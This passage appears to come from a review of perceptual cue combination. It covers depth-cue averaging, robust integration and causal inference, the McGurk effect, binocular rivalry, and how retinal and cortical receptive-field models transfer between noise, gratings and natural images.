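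Defenders of averaging can explain why surfaces look deeper with two cues than with one by counting the flatness of the screen as another cue. Simon Watt and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that the focus cues in displays indicate a flat screen whatever the picture shows. On this view, a display meant to contain only texture also contains conflicting cues to flatness. Suppose a surface is 10 mm deep, and texture, disparity and flatness have reliabilities of 2, 4 and 2 in suitable units. With texture alone, people should see 2/(2 + 2) × 10 = 5 mm of depth. With disparity alone they should see 6.7 mm, and with both 7.5 mm, because flatness then makes up a smaller share of the total reliability.

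Kemp and colleagues tested this reply by adding much stronger flatness cues. Seven people looked at a picture of a textured surface with one eye and with both. The surface looked just as deep with both eyes open, even though disparity then clearly indicated a flat picture. Seven others judged depth from disparity, and saw about as much depth when large round dots indicated a flat surface as when tiny dots gave very little information. The evidence that flatness cues had no effect was moderate in the first test and weak in the second. Kemp and colleagues also found that people overestimated depth in five of six conditions in the original experiment. Flatness cues cannot explain this, because they should only reduce perceived depth.

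These results weaken the reply without refuting it. The added flatness cues disagreed with the other cue by the full depth of the surface, and under robust combination a cue that disagrees so strongly may lose its influence. Blur is much less reliable, so the visual system might treat the same disagreement as noise. Buckley and Frisby's experiment with pinholes also suggests that focus affects the depth people see.

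In several earlier experiments, people saw too little depth in distant disparity displays, as if they had failed to take the distance into account. Hillis and colleagues attributed this to the texture, which indicated a flat surface in nearly all of those displays. As the distance grows, disparity becomes less reliable and the texture gets more weight, so the surface should look flatter even to someone who judges the distance correctly.

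The difficulty is clearest for objects that move towards or away from the viewer. As an object approaches, its image grows and its disparity changes. To isolate disparity, an experimenter has to keep the image the same size, which indicates that the object isn't moving. Goutcher, Murray and Benz (2022), in *Image statistics determine the integration of visual cues to motion-in-depth*, therefore avoided single-cue displays. They measured the weights and the scatter with both cues present, then calculated the scatter for disparity alone. Since σ² = w_Dσ_D², that scatter is σ_D² = σ²/w_D.

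Goutcher and colleagues then enlarged the moving square from 10 mm to 60 mm across. This made the change in image size more reliable without changing disparity, so the calculated scatter of disparity should have stayed the same, but it increased. They attribute this to the uncertain relation between each cue and the actual movement, since the same change in image size can result from many combinations of object size, distance and speed. A model based on a million simulated movements reproduced the pattern. So standard averaging can fail even when no display isolates a cue.

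A single-cue display can also distort the measured reliability of a cue. If texture has a weight of 0.2 and disparity stays fixed, a change of 10 degrees in texture moves the percept by only 2 degrees, so the observer seems less sensitive to texture than they are. Scarfe raised this concern about several published experiments, and Scheller and colleagues tested their own displays for it with twelve new observers. Covering one eye to remove the fixed disparity did not make people better at judging size, and blurring the edges to weaken the fixed size cue did not make them better at judging disparity. In both cases, the data favoured no effect by about seven to one. These results suggest that the fixed cues did not distort measured reliability in those displays, but the fixed cue may be stronger in others.

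Researchers can also check the theory by measuring how the eyes respond. In May 2026 Scarfe and colleagues presented an analysis of how people's eyes turn and focus on targets between 33 cm and 2 metres away. They could use the responses to each cue alone to predict the responses to disparity, blur and size together, more clearly for turning than for focusing. These responses don't depend on whether a match looks satisfactory, so the hesitation that Muller and colleagues observed can't affect them. But the predictions still come from displays that isolate each cue, and isolating a cue creates conflicts.

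### How small is small enough

The visual system can respond differently to a conflict only if it detects the conflict. With the noise in the running example, even an ideal detector given the direction of any conflict would correctly judge whether a 3-degree conflict was present on only 63 per cent of single views, compared with 87 per cent for a 10-degree conflict. So perception could hardly switch to another mode for 3-degree conflicts without switching almost as often for ordinary surfaces.

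This argument applies to one view at a time. Over hundreds of trials, the visual system could learn that texture indicates a steeper slant than disparity, even if it couldn't detect the difference on any one trial. Experimenters guard against this by using equal and opposite conflicts, which average to zero. But the cues still disagree more often than usual, and an observer might learn that too. Comparing cue weights from the first and last trials of a session would show whether this happens.

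Degrees may also be the wrong unit for deciding what is small. In a second experiment, Goutcher and colleagues asked nine people to detect conflicts between changing size and changing disparity. They created the conflicts by altering how far, how fast or when the size cue moved, and compared the three types by how much an object would have to grow or shrink to produce each conflict. By this measure, people detected timing conflicts at much smaller values than the other two. A model based on how rarely the two signals occur together explained this result, but models based on the difference between the distances the two cues indicated did not.

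That supports Landy and colleagues' view that the natural range of discrepancies should set the limit, although Goutcher and colleagues simulated the movements and did not measure them in real scenes. It also means that an experimenter can't assume that all 5-degree conflicts in slant are equally harmless when the cues or surfaces differ.

The small conflicts are probably less of a problem in these experiments than the displays used to isolate each cue. People miss most of the conflicts, still average the cues when they conflict by 15 degrees, and give matches that fit the predictions reasonably well. The displays that supply those predictions depart further from normal viewing, because isolating a cue usually puts it in conflict with everything else in view. Muller and colleagues avoided that problem, but their test could not detect a modest change in the cue weights.

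A weight of 0.8 for disparity is therefore a fair estimate of how much someone relies on disparity when viewing surfaces with consistent cues on the same screen. The estimate is less certain for a real board at the same slant, because focus and blur would agree with disparity instead of indicating a flat screen, and texture would probably count for less.

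## What happens when the conflict is large

With the noise in the running example, two estimates of the same slant differ by more than 20 degrees in fewer than one view in 100,000. A viewer whose estimates differ by that much therefore has good reason to suspect a cause other than noise. The pattern on the surface may be uneven, or the two cues may come from different surfaces. Averaging would then produce a slant that no surface in view has. Landy and colleagues predicted in 1995 that the visual system would stop averaging in such cases.

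### When one cue loses its influence

Girshick and Banks (2009), in *Probabilistic combination of slant information*, tested this prediction by varying the size of the conflict between texture and disparity. Observers saw a weighted average of the two slants when the conflict was small, but when it was large, they saw the slant indicated by one cue and ignored the other. They sometimes ignored texture and sometimes disparity, and the ignored cue was not always the more variable one.

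That last result rules out the idea that the visual system simply drops the less reliable cue. The averaging formulas assume that errors follow a bell curve, in which an error of more than four standard deviations almost never happens. Under that assumption, the best estimate is always the weighted average, however far apart the cues are. Girshick and Banks explain the result by assuming instead that large errors are more common than in a bell curve (a distribution with "heavier tails"). The best estimate is then close to the average for small conflicts and close to one cue for large ones.

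Suppose estimates from texture are usually accurate to within 2 degrees, but one surface in fifty has an uneven pattern that causes an error of 30 degrees. Estimates from disparity vary more but are never badly wrong. When the two cues differ by 30 degrees, the texture estimate is probably the wrong one, even though texture is more precise on most surfaces. The variability of a cue's estimates determines its weight when the conflict is small, but whether the cue is still used in a large conflict depends on how often it produces large errors.

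Girshick and Banks also found that when observers rejected one cue, they no longer had conscious access to the slant from each cue. So observers were probably not noticing two slants and choosing which to report.

Eye movements support this. In *Depth cue combination in spontaneous eye movements*, Wismeijer, Erkelens and colleagues (2010) showed six people planes whose perspective and disparity indicated different tilts (the direction in which a surface slopes away). The participants looked wherever they liked for three seconds, then reported the plane's orientation. When the tilts differed by up to 45 degrees, the reports fell between them. When they differed by 90 or 180 degrees, the reports followed one cue, and which one depended mostly on the person.

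The participants' saccades, the quick jumps of the eyes between points, tended to run along the slope of the surface, and they showed the same change from averaging the cues to following one. People who gave more weight to disparity in their reports also did so in their saccades. Nobody had told them which way to move their eyes, so a strategy for answering the question is unlikely to explain the pattern. But vergence, the turning of the eyes inwards or outwards to meet at a given depth, followed disparity throughout. So a finding about how people combine cues in one response may not hold for another, even when looking at the same surface.

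### Surfaces that break a cue's assumption

An upright trapezoidal board with its top edge shorter than its bottom edge can have the same outline, from where the viewer stands, as a rectangle leaning away. If a viewer looking with both eyes assumes that the board is a rectangle, its shape indicates a steep slant while disparity indicates none. The two cues no longer conflict if the viewer accepts that the board is a trapezoid.

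Knill (2007), in *Robust cue integration*, built a theory on this observation. Most cues available to one eye depend on an assumption about the scene, for example that a shape is regular or a texture is even. The assumption is usually true, but a large conflict with other cues is evidence that it is false in this case. A rational viewer would then switch to a weaker assumption, and an experimenter would measure a lower weight for the cue.

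Knill worked the theory out for ellipses. A slanted circle produces an elliptical image, and people readily see an ellipse as a slanted circle. Let A be the height of the image divided by its width, and S the slant of the surface. If a share π of the ellipses in the world are circles and the rest have various shapes, the probability of seeing A at slant S is

p(A | S) = π p(A | S, circle) + (1 − π) p(A | S, other ellipse).

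The first term is large only over a narrow range of slants, because a circle at a given slant can produce only one image shape, apart from measurement error. The second term is spread widely, because an ellipse of unknown shape could produce the image at almost any slant. If disparity indicates a slant close to the one that fits a circle, the first term dominates and the shape has a strong influence. If disparity indicates a very different slant, the first term is almost zero and the second dominates. The shape then has less influence, but it still has some because ellipses that aren't circles also tend to be fairly round.

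In two experiments, each with eight students, participants saw ellipses filled with random dots and turned a line until it looked perpendicular to the surface. Disparity always indicated a slant of 35 degrees in the first experiment and 55 in the second, while the ellipses ranged from squashed to stretched. For example, an ellipse 0.8 times as high as it is wide, slanted at 35 degrees, produces about the same image as a circle slanted at 49 degrees, so the two cues conflict by 14 degrees. The largest conflicts were about 25 degrees. The students also judged circles at various slants, with both cues in agreement, so that Knill could convert each line setting into the slant of a circle that would produce the same setting.

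People gave shape the most weight when the ellipse was nearly a circle, and gradually less as the conflict grew. When shape indicated a much steeper slant than disparity did, the weight given to shape levelled off above zero. Knill averaged over trials and people, which could make a sudden rejection look gradual. But if people had rejected the cue completely, the average weight should have kept falling towards zero.

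Two of the displays rule out the possibility that shape gets less weight for a squashed ellipse simply because its shape is harder to measure and therefore less reliable. An ellipse with a ratio of 0.6 at 35 degrees and one with a ratio of 0.9 at 55 degrees both produce an image about half as high as it is wide, so the error in measuring that image should be about the same. Yet shape had a weight of 0.15 in the first case, where the conflict was 26 degrees, and 0.41 in the second, where it was 4 degrees. Disparity is also more reliable at the steeper slant, which should have reduced the weight of shape there.

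Knill's model fitted the average weights well, but he adjusted four quantities to fit ten averages in each experiment. One of the four, the error in measuring the image's shape, can be checked independently. Its fitted value was 0.024 in one experiment and 0.036 in the other, within the range of 0.02 to 0.04 that other researchers had measured directly. However, the fitted share of ellipses that were not circles was 12 per cent in the first experiment and 4 per cent in the second, even though people living in the same world should have similar expectations about it. The difference could just about be due to chance, and Knill attributes it to his approximate figures for the noise in disparity.

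Knill simulated a viewer who expects 90 per cent of ellipses to be circles. Allowing for the other 10 per cent reduced the weight the viewer gave to shape, even at the smallest conflicts. The possibility that the assumption is false therefore affects the weights at every size of conflict, though it matters more when the conflict is large.

### One source or two

Sights and sounds often come from different things. People hear a ventriloquist's voice as coming from the puppet because its mouth moves in time with the words, but they don't attribute a voice to a bird they happen to see through the window. In perception, causal inference means judging whether two signals come from one source before combining them. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) worked out how an ideal observer would do this.

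The observer starts with a prior probability p that two signals have a common source. After receiving the signals x₁ and x₂, the observer updates it by Bayes' rule, which *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* applies in the same way to data from brain scans:

P(one source | x₁, x₂) = p P(x₁, x₂ | one source) / P(x₁, x₂),

where

P(x₁, x₂) = p P(x₁, x₂ | one source) + (1 − p) P(x₁, x₂ | two sources).

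The running example shows how this works if we consider only the difference d between the two slant estimates. If texture and disparity come from the same slant, d differs from zero only because of noise, and its variance is 16 + 4 = 20. If they come from unrelated slants, each spread around the same average with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the variance of d is 20 + 400 + 400 = 820. Write N(d, v) for the height at d of a bell curve centred on zero with variance v. With a prior of 0.5, the formula becomes

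P(one source | d) = N(d, 20) / (N(d, 20) + N(d, 820)).

At a difference of 3 degrees, the two heights are 0.071 and 0.014, so the probability of a common source is 0.071/(0.071 + 0.014), or about 0.84. This probability falls to 0.36 at 10 degrees and to below 0.001 at 20 degrees.

To estimate the slant with the smallest average squared error, the observer averages the estimates for one source and for two, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose disparity indicates 40 degrees and texture 50, and the task is to judge the surface that disparity belongs to. With one source, the best estimate is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 42 degrees. With two, texture is irrelevant and the best estimate is about 40 degrees. If the probabilities of one source and two are 0.36 and 0.64, the final estimate is 0.36 × 42 + 0.64 × 40, or about 40.7 degrees.

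So texture moves the percept by 0.5 degrees when the estimates differ by 3 degrees, by 0.7 when they differ by 10, and by almost nothing when they differ by 20. Landy and colleagues described this influence curve, but here it follows from a calculation about sources.

The measured weight of texture for this observer would be about 0.17 at a conflict of 3 degrees, 0.07 at 10 degrees and zero at 20 degrees. Someone who tested only at 20 degrees would conclude that the observer ignores texture, when the observer does use it on every surface where the cues roughly agree.

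The probability that two cues share a common source depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 0.5, that probability is only 0.03 at a conflict of 15 degrees, yet the observers tested by Muller and colleagues still averaged the cues at that conflict. With a prior of 0.99, the probability is 0.72. Such a high prior is reasonable for texture and disparity, because a textured patch and the disparities within it nearly always belong to one surface. But a researcher who can choose the prior after seeing the results can explain almost any of them, so the theory is testable only if one prior has to fit the whole range of conflicts.

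Körding and colleagues tested the model this way with sight and sound. Nineteen people saw a brief flash at one of five positions, heard a tone at one of the same positions, or both, and pressed buttons to report where each had been. The flash shifted the perceived position of the tone towards its own, and its relative influence was weaker when the two were further apart. With four fitted parameters, the model explained 97 per cent of the variance in 250 response frequencies, including those for flashes and tones in the same place. A model that always merged the two signals explained only 56 per cent of the variance in how strongly the flash shifted the tone's perceived position. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a review of later work, also describes a gradual change from merging to separating, with partial merging in between.

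The fitted prior was only 0.28, so the participants mostly treated the flash and the tone as unrelated. The experiment may be partly responsible, because the flash and tone coincided in only five of the 25 combinations, and anyone who paid attention could learn that they seldom belonged together. Brunswik's objection to separating variables that normally go together applies here. The form of the calculation may hold outside the laboratory, but there is little reason to expect a prior of 0.28 there.

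A good fit also doesn't prove that the brain computes probabilities. If Kemp and colleagues are right that the visual system doesn't keep track of reliability, it couldn't distinguish differences between cues caused by noise from those caused by separate sources in the way the formula requires.

### Does the brain do something extra?

Critics who say that large conflicts provoke "a different kind of processing" may mean that the same mechanism is working in a different range, or that a different mechanism is involved. Causal inference fits the first meaning, because the observer makes the same calculation for every pair of signals and a large conflict only changes the answer. A different mechanism would be a process that has no role when the cues agree, such as one that detects an error and then repairs the percept.

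The weight of a cue in a large conflict is a bad estimate of its weight in an ordinary scene, whether one mechanism handles both or each has its own. If there is one mechanism, researchers can still fit a model to data from large conflicts and calculate what happens when the cues agree. If there are two, those data provide no information about the mechanism that handles ordinary scenes. To find out which is true, researchers can fit a model to either small or large conflicts and see whether it predicts the results for the other with the same settings.

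Rideaux and Welchman (2018), in *Proscription supports robust perceptual integration by suppression in human visual cortex*, looked for the process in the brain. They extended Goncalves and Welchman's idea that neurons responding to mismatches between the two eyes' images help people see depth. In their model, some units respond best when texture and disparity indicate the same slant, but most respond best when the two differ. Each unit increases the evidence for some slants and reduces it for others. When the cues roughly agree, the evidence is strongest for a slant between the two, as in averaging. When they disagree strongly, suppression cancels the evidence for the slants in between, and the evidence is strongest for the slant indicated by the more reliable cue. However, Girshick and Banks reported that their observers sometimes rejected the less variable, and so more reliable, cue.

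Rideaux and Welchman then measured how finely people discriminated slants when texture was about twice as informative as disparity. If people average the cues, adding a second cue should help whatever slant it indicates. But with a strong conflict, people did worse than with texture alone, though better than with disparity alone. The suppression model predicted this better than averaging did, by a factor of about 14.

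Rideaux and Welchman did not include causal inference in this comparison, but it can also make people less precise. At intermediate conflicts, noise makes the cues seem to share a source on some trials but not others, so texture shifts the percept on some trials and hardly affects it on the rest. In the running example, judgements have a standard deviation of about 1.8 degrees when the cues agree, 2.0 with disparity alone, and 2.1 when the cues conflict by 10 degrees. The effect is small but in the right direction. The loss of precision is therefore evidence against simple averaging, but it does not show that the brain needs a separate process for conflicts.

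The more direct evidence concerns GABA, the main chemical that neurons use to inhibit one another. In 18 people, Rideaux and Welchman measured its concentration around V3B/KO, a region of visual cortex that helps combine depth cues. People with more GABA there discriminated conflicting stimuli better (a correlation of 0.75), but GABA was almost unrelated to how well they discriminated consistent ones (0.10). The model had predicted this difference. When the researchers passed a weak electric current through the scalp over the same region, people combined cues less well.

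With 18 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.91. The scanner also measured GABA in a whole block of tissue while people were at rest, so this measurement can't show that neurons tuned to mismatches were responsible. If the model is right, the connections stay the same for every stimulus and suppression affects the result only when the cues are far apart, so no mechanism switches on specifically for conflicts.

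Evidence from monkeys also suggests that disparity and motion are processed at a shared site. Armendariz, Ban and colleagues (2019), in *Areal differences in depth cue integration between monkey and human*, scanned two macaques as they viewed a square that appeared nearer or farther than its surroundings. A computer used activity in area MT to classify the square as near or far, and it was more accurate when disparity and motion agreed than when they indicated opposite depths. This is what we would expect if MT normally merges the two cues.

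### Mismatched lips and voice

The McGurk effect is the strongest candidate for a separate mechanism. If a recording of someone saying "ba" accompanies a film of the same person's lips forming "ga", many people hear "da", which was in neither. This seems quite unlike rejecting a cue, but "da" might be a compromise between the two signals, much as 42 degrees is between 40 and 50. Speakers make "b" with the lips, "g" at the back of the mouth and "d" in between.

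In *Distinct cortical locations for integration of audiovisual speech and the McGurk effect*, Erickson, Zielinski and colleagues (2014) scanned ten people as they watched and heard syllables. The researchers looked for brain areas that responded more to sight and sound together than to either alone. For ordinary syllables, they found one such area in the left superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain. For McGurk syllables, they found two areas a little farther forward, on the neighbouring ridge. They suggest that the groove compares and combines the signals and that the ridge produces the "corrected" syllable.

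*Effects of invisible lip movements on phonetic perception* lists this result among several reports of different neural mechanisms for the two kinds of speech. The result is weaker than that, because a significant response to one kind of speech in the groove and to the other on the ridge does not show that either place responds differently to the two. In some participants, ordinary syllables also activated places similar to those that McGurk syllables activated. The ordinary syllables all came in the first run and the McGurk syllables in the second. Erickson and colleagues partly guarded against differences between the runs by comparing each kind of speech with sound-only and silent syllables from the same run.

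They also point out that they didn't test mismatched syllables that fail to produce an illusion, so the activity on the ridge may reflect the mismatch and not the new syllable. According to *The McGurk Illusion*, researchers have found more activity in the groove when people experience the illusion than when they perceive matching speech, and people experience the illusion less often after magnetic stimulation that reduces activity there. So the groove, which combines sight and sound in ordinary speech, probably contributes to the McGurk effect, whether or not the ridge does too.

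A different objection is that how often people experience the McGurk illusion hardly predicts how much seeing a speaker's face helps them understand speech in noise. In the studies described in *What accounts for individual differences in susceptibility to the McGurk effect?* (Brown, Hedayati and colleagues, 2018), some people never report the illusion and others report it every time. Researchers often treat this rate as a measure of how well someone combines sight and sound. If it is, people who often experience the illusion should also gain more from seeing the face, but across twelve kinds of noisy speech, the rate explained at most 4 per cent of the variation in that gain.

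In *Audiovisual speech perception*, Van Engen, Dey and colleagues (2022) want researchers to move beyond the McGurk effect. An earlier version of the paper calls tasks based on the effect "ill-suited" to studying how people perceive speech in real life.

John Magnotti and Michael Beauchamp proposed in 2017 that a single causal-inference model covers both ordinary speech and the illusion. In their model, the listener judges how likely it is that the voice and the mouth belong to the same speaker, then averages the merged syllable and the heard one, weighted by that likelihood. The model also explains why swapping the syllables, so that the voice says "ga" and the lips form "ba", usually produces no illusion, since this mismatch is stronger evidence of two speakers. The same model without causal inference predicted neither result well.

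A single mechanism is compatible with the weak correlation between people. Suppose two people have the sensory noise of the slant example but different prior probabilities of a common source, 0.5 and 0.9. When their estimates differ by 3 degrees, they put the probability of a common source at 0.84 and 0.98, so they combine the cues to almost the same degree. When the estimates differ by 10 degrees, the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.83, so the second person merges the cues far more. These two people would therefore differ greatly in a test with large conflicts but hardly at all in one with matching cues. Other differences between people also matter. Brown and colleagues found that people who were better at seeing where in the mouth a speaker forms a consonant differed in how often they experienced the illusion.

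So the weak correlation is only weak evidence for a separate mechanism, but it is a good reason not to use the illusion to measure how much a particular person gains from seeing a speaker's face. Even if Magnotti and Beauchamp are right, how often a person experiences the illusion depends on both that ability and the person's prior, and the prior matters much less when the lips and voice match.

### Conflicts between the eyes

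If each eye sees a different picture in the same place, people usually see the two pictures alternate every few seconds rather than blend. This is binocular rivalry. Experimenters usually produce it with mirrors or goggles, and the result is geometrically impossible, because two objects would have to occupy the same place. Rideaux and Welchman regard rivalry as what happens when a conflict grows beyond the range in which perception follows only one cue, and think the same suppression may cause both. But people almost never notice rivalry in daily life, so it might be an artefact of impossible stimuli.

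Han, Blake and colleagues (2024), in *Binocular rivalry under naturalistic geometry*, tested this in virtual reality. They placed striped patterns in a corridor full of ordinary depth cues and asked people to report what they saw from moment to moment. In the first experiment, 14 people saw the patterns either in the same place, as in a conventional experiment, or one behind the other. The second arrangement was more plausible, but each eye still saw only one of the patterns. What people saw switched about 29 times on average in both arrangements.

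In the second experiment, a near card hid part of a farther card from one eye but not the other, as happens whenever someone looks past the edge of a door. Eight people averaged 23 switches when the patterns moved and 24 when they were still. The time between switches also varied much as it does in conventional rivalry.

Han and colleagues had no unnatural arrangement to compare with this one, so they tested whether the number of switches was greater than zero, which is an easy test to pass. People saw one clear picture only about 54 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent in the first experiment. The researchers suggest that the larger patterns caused this drop, but the natural layout may also have weakened rivalry. When the patterns were still, people saw both cards for longer than they saw only the near one, so they favoured the view that contained more of the scene.

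The researchers also simulated a room containing two flat objects and calculated what each eye would see. In 10 to 30 per cent of the arrangements, depending on how far apart in depth the objects were, the two views differed too much to fuse. A cluttered room would produce more such cases. Large conflicts between the eyes are therefore common in natural scenes, and a stimulus isn't unnatural merely because it contains one.

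Han and colleagues point out that natural conflicts differ from laboratory ones in more than their geometry, which may explain why people seldom notice rivalry. In natural conflicts, one eye's picture is often much stronger than the other's, people are usually attending to something else, and they don't look at one spot for long. The experiments changed only the layout and kept these other conditions close to the usual laboratory ones. They show that a plausible layout doesn't prevent rivalry, but they don't measure how often it occurs when people are free to look around.

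## Do findings in the brain transfer between artificial and natural stimuli?

Judgements of slant or syllables show what people perceive, but not whether a neuron processes gratings and natural scenes in the same way. Researchers can test that by fitting a model to a neuron's responses to one kind of stimulus and using it to predict the neuron's responses to another. If a model fitted to responses to gratings also predicts responses to films, what researchers learned about the neuron from gratings holds for films too.

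### Fitting on one stimulus and testing on another

David and Gallant (2005), in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, worked out how to fit and score such models. They recorded from 72 V1 neurons in two macaques. Each animal kept its eyes on a fixed point while a film played over the neuron's receptive field. The film imitated the series of image patches the neuron would receive if the animal were looking around a natural scene. David and Gallant set the model's weights with about 90 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. A model with hundreds of weights can fit the random variation in a recording, so testing it on the same data can overstate how well it predicts a neuron's responses.

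The usual score is explained variance, the square of the correlation between the predicted and the recorded firing rates. Even a perfect model can't reach 100 per cent, because a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies. The highest score possible given this noise is called the noise ceiling. Suppose, in invented units, that the film causes a variance of 6 in the firing rate and that random variation adds 40 on any one showing. Averaging over ten showings reduces the random part to 4, so the film accounts for 6/10 of the variance in the average, and the ceiling is 60 per cent. A model that explains 30 per cent of the variance in the average has therefore explained half of what it could. Some researchers report the correlation instead of its square, which gives a higher number for the same fit. For this model, the corrected correlation would be √0.5, or about 0.71, rather than 0.5.

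David and Gallant also corrected for the limited data behind the weights. They refitted each model on fractions of the data, measured how its score rose with the amount of data, and extrapolated to an unlimited supply. Their first model was a single filter followed by a threshold. The second ignored the exact position of light and dark stripes, as complex cells do. Before any correction, the two models explained 13 and 19 per cent of the variance on average. After correction for both noise and limited data, which was possible for 49 of the neurons, they explained 21 and 40 per cent, so the second model's lead grew from 6 to 19 percentage points.

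When a model fails on a new kind of stimulus, fitting the same type of model to that stimulus helps to explain why. For example, a model fitted to noise might explain 70 per cent of the explainable variance for fresh noise but only 30 per cent for a film. If the same type of model, fitted to films, still explains only 30 per cent for a new film, it lacks something that matters for films, whatever its settings. If it explains 70 per cent, this type of model is adequate for both stimuli, but its best settings differ between them.

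### Filters that change in the visual cortex

In 2004, David, Gallant and William Vinje compared natural films with gratings in V1 of awake macaques. They fitted models to neurons' responses to either natural films or a rapid sequence of gratings, then tested both sets of models on a new film. The models fitted to films predicted the responses more than twice as accurately on average, and did better for over three quarters of the neurons. The two sets of models differed mainly in their inhibitory parts. Gratings may therefore reveal much the same excitatory patterns as films, but they are a poorer guide to what suppresses a V1 neuron.

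That experiment tested predictions only for films. In *Natural vs. synthetic stimuli for estimating receptive fields* (2012), Vargha Talebi and Curtis Baker tested more combinations. They mapped simple cells in the cat's area 18, another early visual area, with natural images, white noise (in which the brightness of every point is random) and briefly flashed bars. They then used the model fitted to each set to predict responses to the others. Models fitted to natural images generalised best, and were also better at predicting the cells' tuning for orientation and stripe spacing. Natural images gave the most useful filters here, despite the correlations in photographs that worried Rust and Movshon.

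The filters need more careful interpretation than the predictions. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008) point out in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* that brightness in natural stimuli is spread asymmetrically around its average, which can bias the filters that standard methods produce. A neuron's receptive field might therefore seem to change between noise and films when only the method's error has changed. Testing on new data gives some protection, because a filter distorted this way should usually predict worse.

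### A retina that noise does not fully describe

The retina should be an easier case because there are fewer stages of processing between the image and the response. Its ganglion cells send signals to the brain, and physiologists usually describe each one as a filter followed by a fixed curve, much like the model that Carandini and colleagues fitted to a guinea pig's retina.

Alexander Heitman and colleagues tested a model of this family in 2016 on the macaque's parasol cells, which come in an ON type that responds to brightening and an OFF type that responds to darkening. The model reproduced responses to white noise accurately but failed on natural images that moved as if the animal's eyes were moving. It still failed after the researchers refitted its settings to those natural images, so it must have lacked some mechanism that the images engaged.

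In *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, Karamanlis and Gollisch (2021) mapped several hundred mouse ganglion cells with white noise, then flashed natural photographs for a fifth of a second each. The white-noise measurements predicted responses to the photographs well for some cells and poorly for others.

One suspected omission is how a ganglion cell adds up light across its receptive field. Physiologists test this with a striped pattern whose light and dark bars repeatedly swap places. The total light in the receptive field stays the same, so a cell that simply adds should not respond. But many cells fire at every swap, because the cells that send them signals pass on increases in input more strongly than decreases. Karamanlis, Schreyer and Gollisch (2022), in *Retinal encoding of natural scenes*, give several reasons why this effect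 might not matter in ordinary scenes. The stripes have high contrast and no coarse variation in brightness, whereas a patch of a natural image rarely fills a receptive field with strong fine detail. Repeated swaps may also push the cell's adaptation into an unnatural range.

Maxwell Turner and Fred Rieke tested this in 2016, again in macaque parasol cells. They compared the response to a patch of a natural image with the response to a uniform spot of the same average brightness. A cell that only adds up light should respond equally to both. ON and OFF cells had both responded to the reversing gratings, which suggested that both types would respond differently to the patch and the spot. OFF cells did, but ON cells responded almost equally to the two.

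Researchers can explain at least part of the difference and could add that explanation to a model. Yu, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation in cone photoreceptors contributes to an unexpected insensitivity*, trace part of the ON cells' behaviour to the light receptors, which adjust to the brightness that reaches them. According to Karamanlis and colleagues, this adjustment is fast enough to act during a single eye fixation, and it alters the balance of excitation and inhibition that reaches the ganglion cell. Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues (2026), in *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina*, found two nonlinear mechanisms in the outer retina that contribute significantly to responses to natural stimuli and are poorly captured by standard models.

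A cell can keep the same preferred direction in natural scenes even though its firing no longer reliably indicates motion in that direction. Certain ganglion cells fire strongly when a grating drifts one way and hardly at all when it drifts back, so their firing indicates the direction of motion in that experiment. Karamanlis and colleagues note that in a natural scene, the same cells may also fire because the light changes, or because something moves in the direction that produced little response with gratings. The combined activity of several such cells still indicates the direction clearly. Recording a single cell with gratings would therefore correctly identify its preferred direction, but would wrongly suggest that the brain could read direction from that cell alone.

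### When noise leaves part of the receptive field idle

In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in both directions on 172 ganglion cells from two marmoset retinas. They fitted one model of each cell to white noise and another to a natural film with simulated eye movements. They then kept the spatial filter from one stimulus and refitted everything else, such as the timing of the response, to the other. Any remaining loss of accuracy must come from the spatial filter.

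Filters predicted responses best when they had been fitted to the same kind of stimulus. For OFF midget cells, which have small receptive fields, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to noise was 0.74 with the filter fitted to noise and about 0.2 lower with the filter fitted to the film. For responses to the film, the correlation was only 0.05 lower with the filter fitted to noise than with the one fitted to the film. Two other cell types showed the same asymmetry, while for ON parasol cells the correlation fell by 0.08 in either direction. In three of the four types, then, filters transferred less well from film to noise than from noise to film, the opposite of what Talebi and Baker found in the cat's cortex.

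The filters differed most in the surround, a ring around the centre of the receptive field where light has the opposite effect. In all four cell types, the surround was stronger in filters fitted to the film than in those fitted to noise, and the midget cells also had a larger centre with the film. Vystrčilová and colleagues conclude that the cells adapt to the statistics of what they are shown. They doubt that the noise simply gave better estimates, because the surround is a well-established feature of these cells and the filters fitted to noise largely lacked it.

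But a cell's measured filter can change even when the cell works the same way. Suppose the surround adds up the brightness of 100 points, each +1 or −1, and inhibits the cell only when the total reaches 30. In white noise the points are independent, so the total has a standard deviation of 10 and reaches 30 less than once in 500 frames. A model fitted to noise would show almost no surround. In a film, a patch of sky can turn nearly all the points bright at once, so a model fitted to the film would show a strong surround, even though the threshold is the same. Similarly, the connections in Rideaux and Welchman's model of conflicting depth cues stay fixed while their effect varies with the input.

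An experimenter could distinguish the two accounts by inserting the same brief test pattern into both the noise and the film and comparing the responses. If the cell had adapted, its response to the test pattern should depend on what came before. Vystrčilová and colleagues say that such a shared test pattern would have been ideal, but their recordings contained none.

The purpose of the stronger surround is also unclear. Neighbouring points in natural scenes have similar brightness, so a surround could reduce the amount of repeated information sent through the optic nerve. The researchers measured how much of this repetition each cell's filter removed from the film. In ON parasol cells, the filter fitted to noise removed 3 per cent and the one fitted to the film removed 10 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for a filter designed to remove it. The filters of the other cell types removed hardly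 any.

### From natural films to laboratory effects

A model fitted only to natural scenes can also be tested on artificial stimuli. *Deep learning models reveal diverse computations in the retina under natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2018) fitted a three-layer neural network to the responses of retinal ganglion cells to natural scenes. A full account followed in 2023. The network predicted responses to new scenes almost as well as the noise in the recordings allowed. It also reproduced effects that physiologists had discovered with artificial stimuli, although the fitting had included none of those stimuli.

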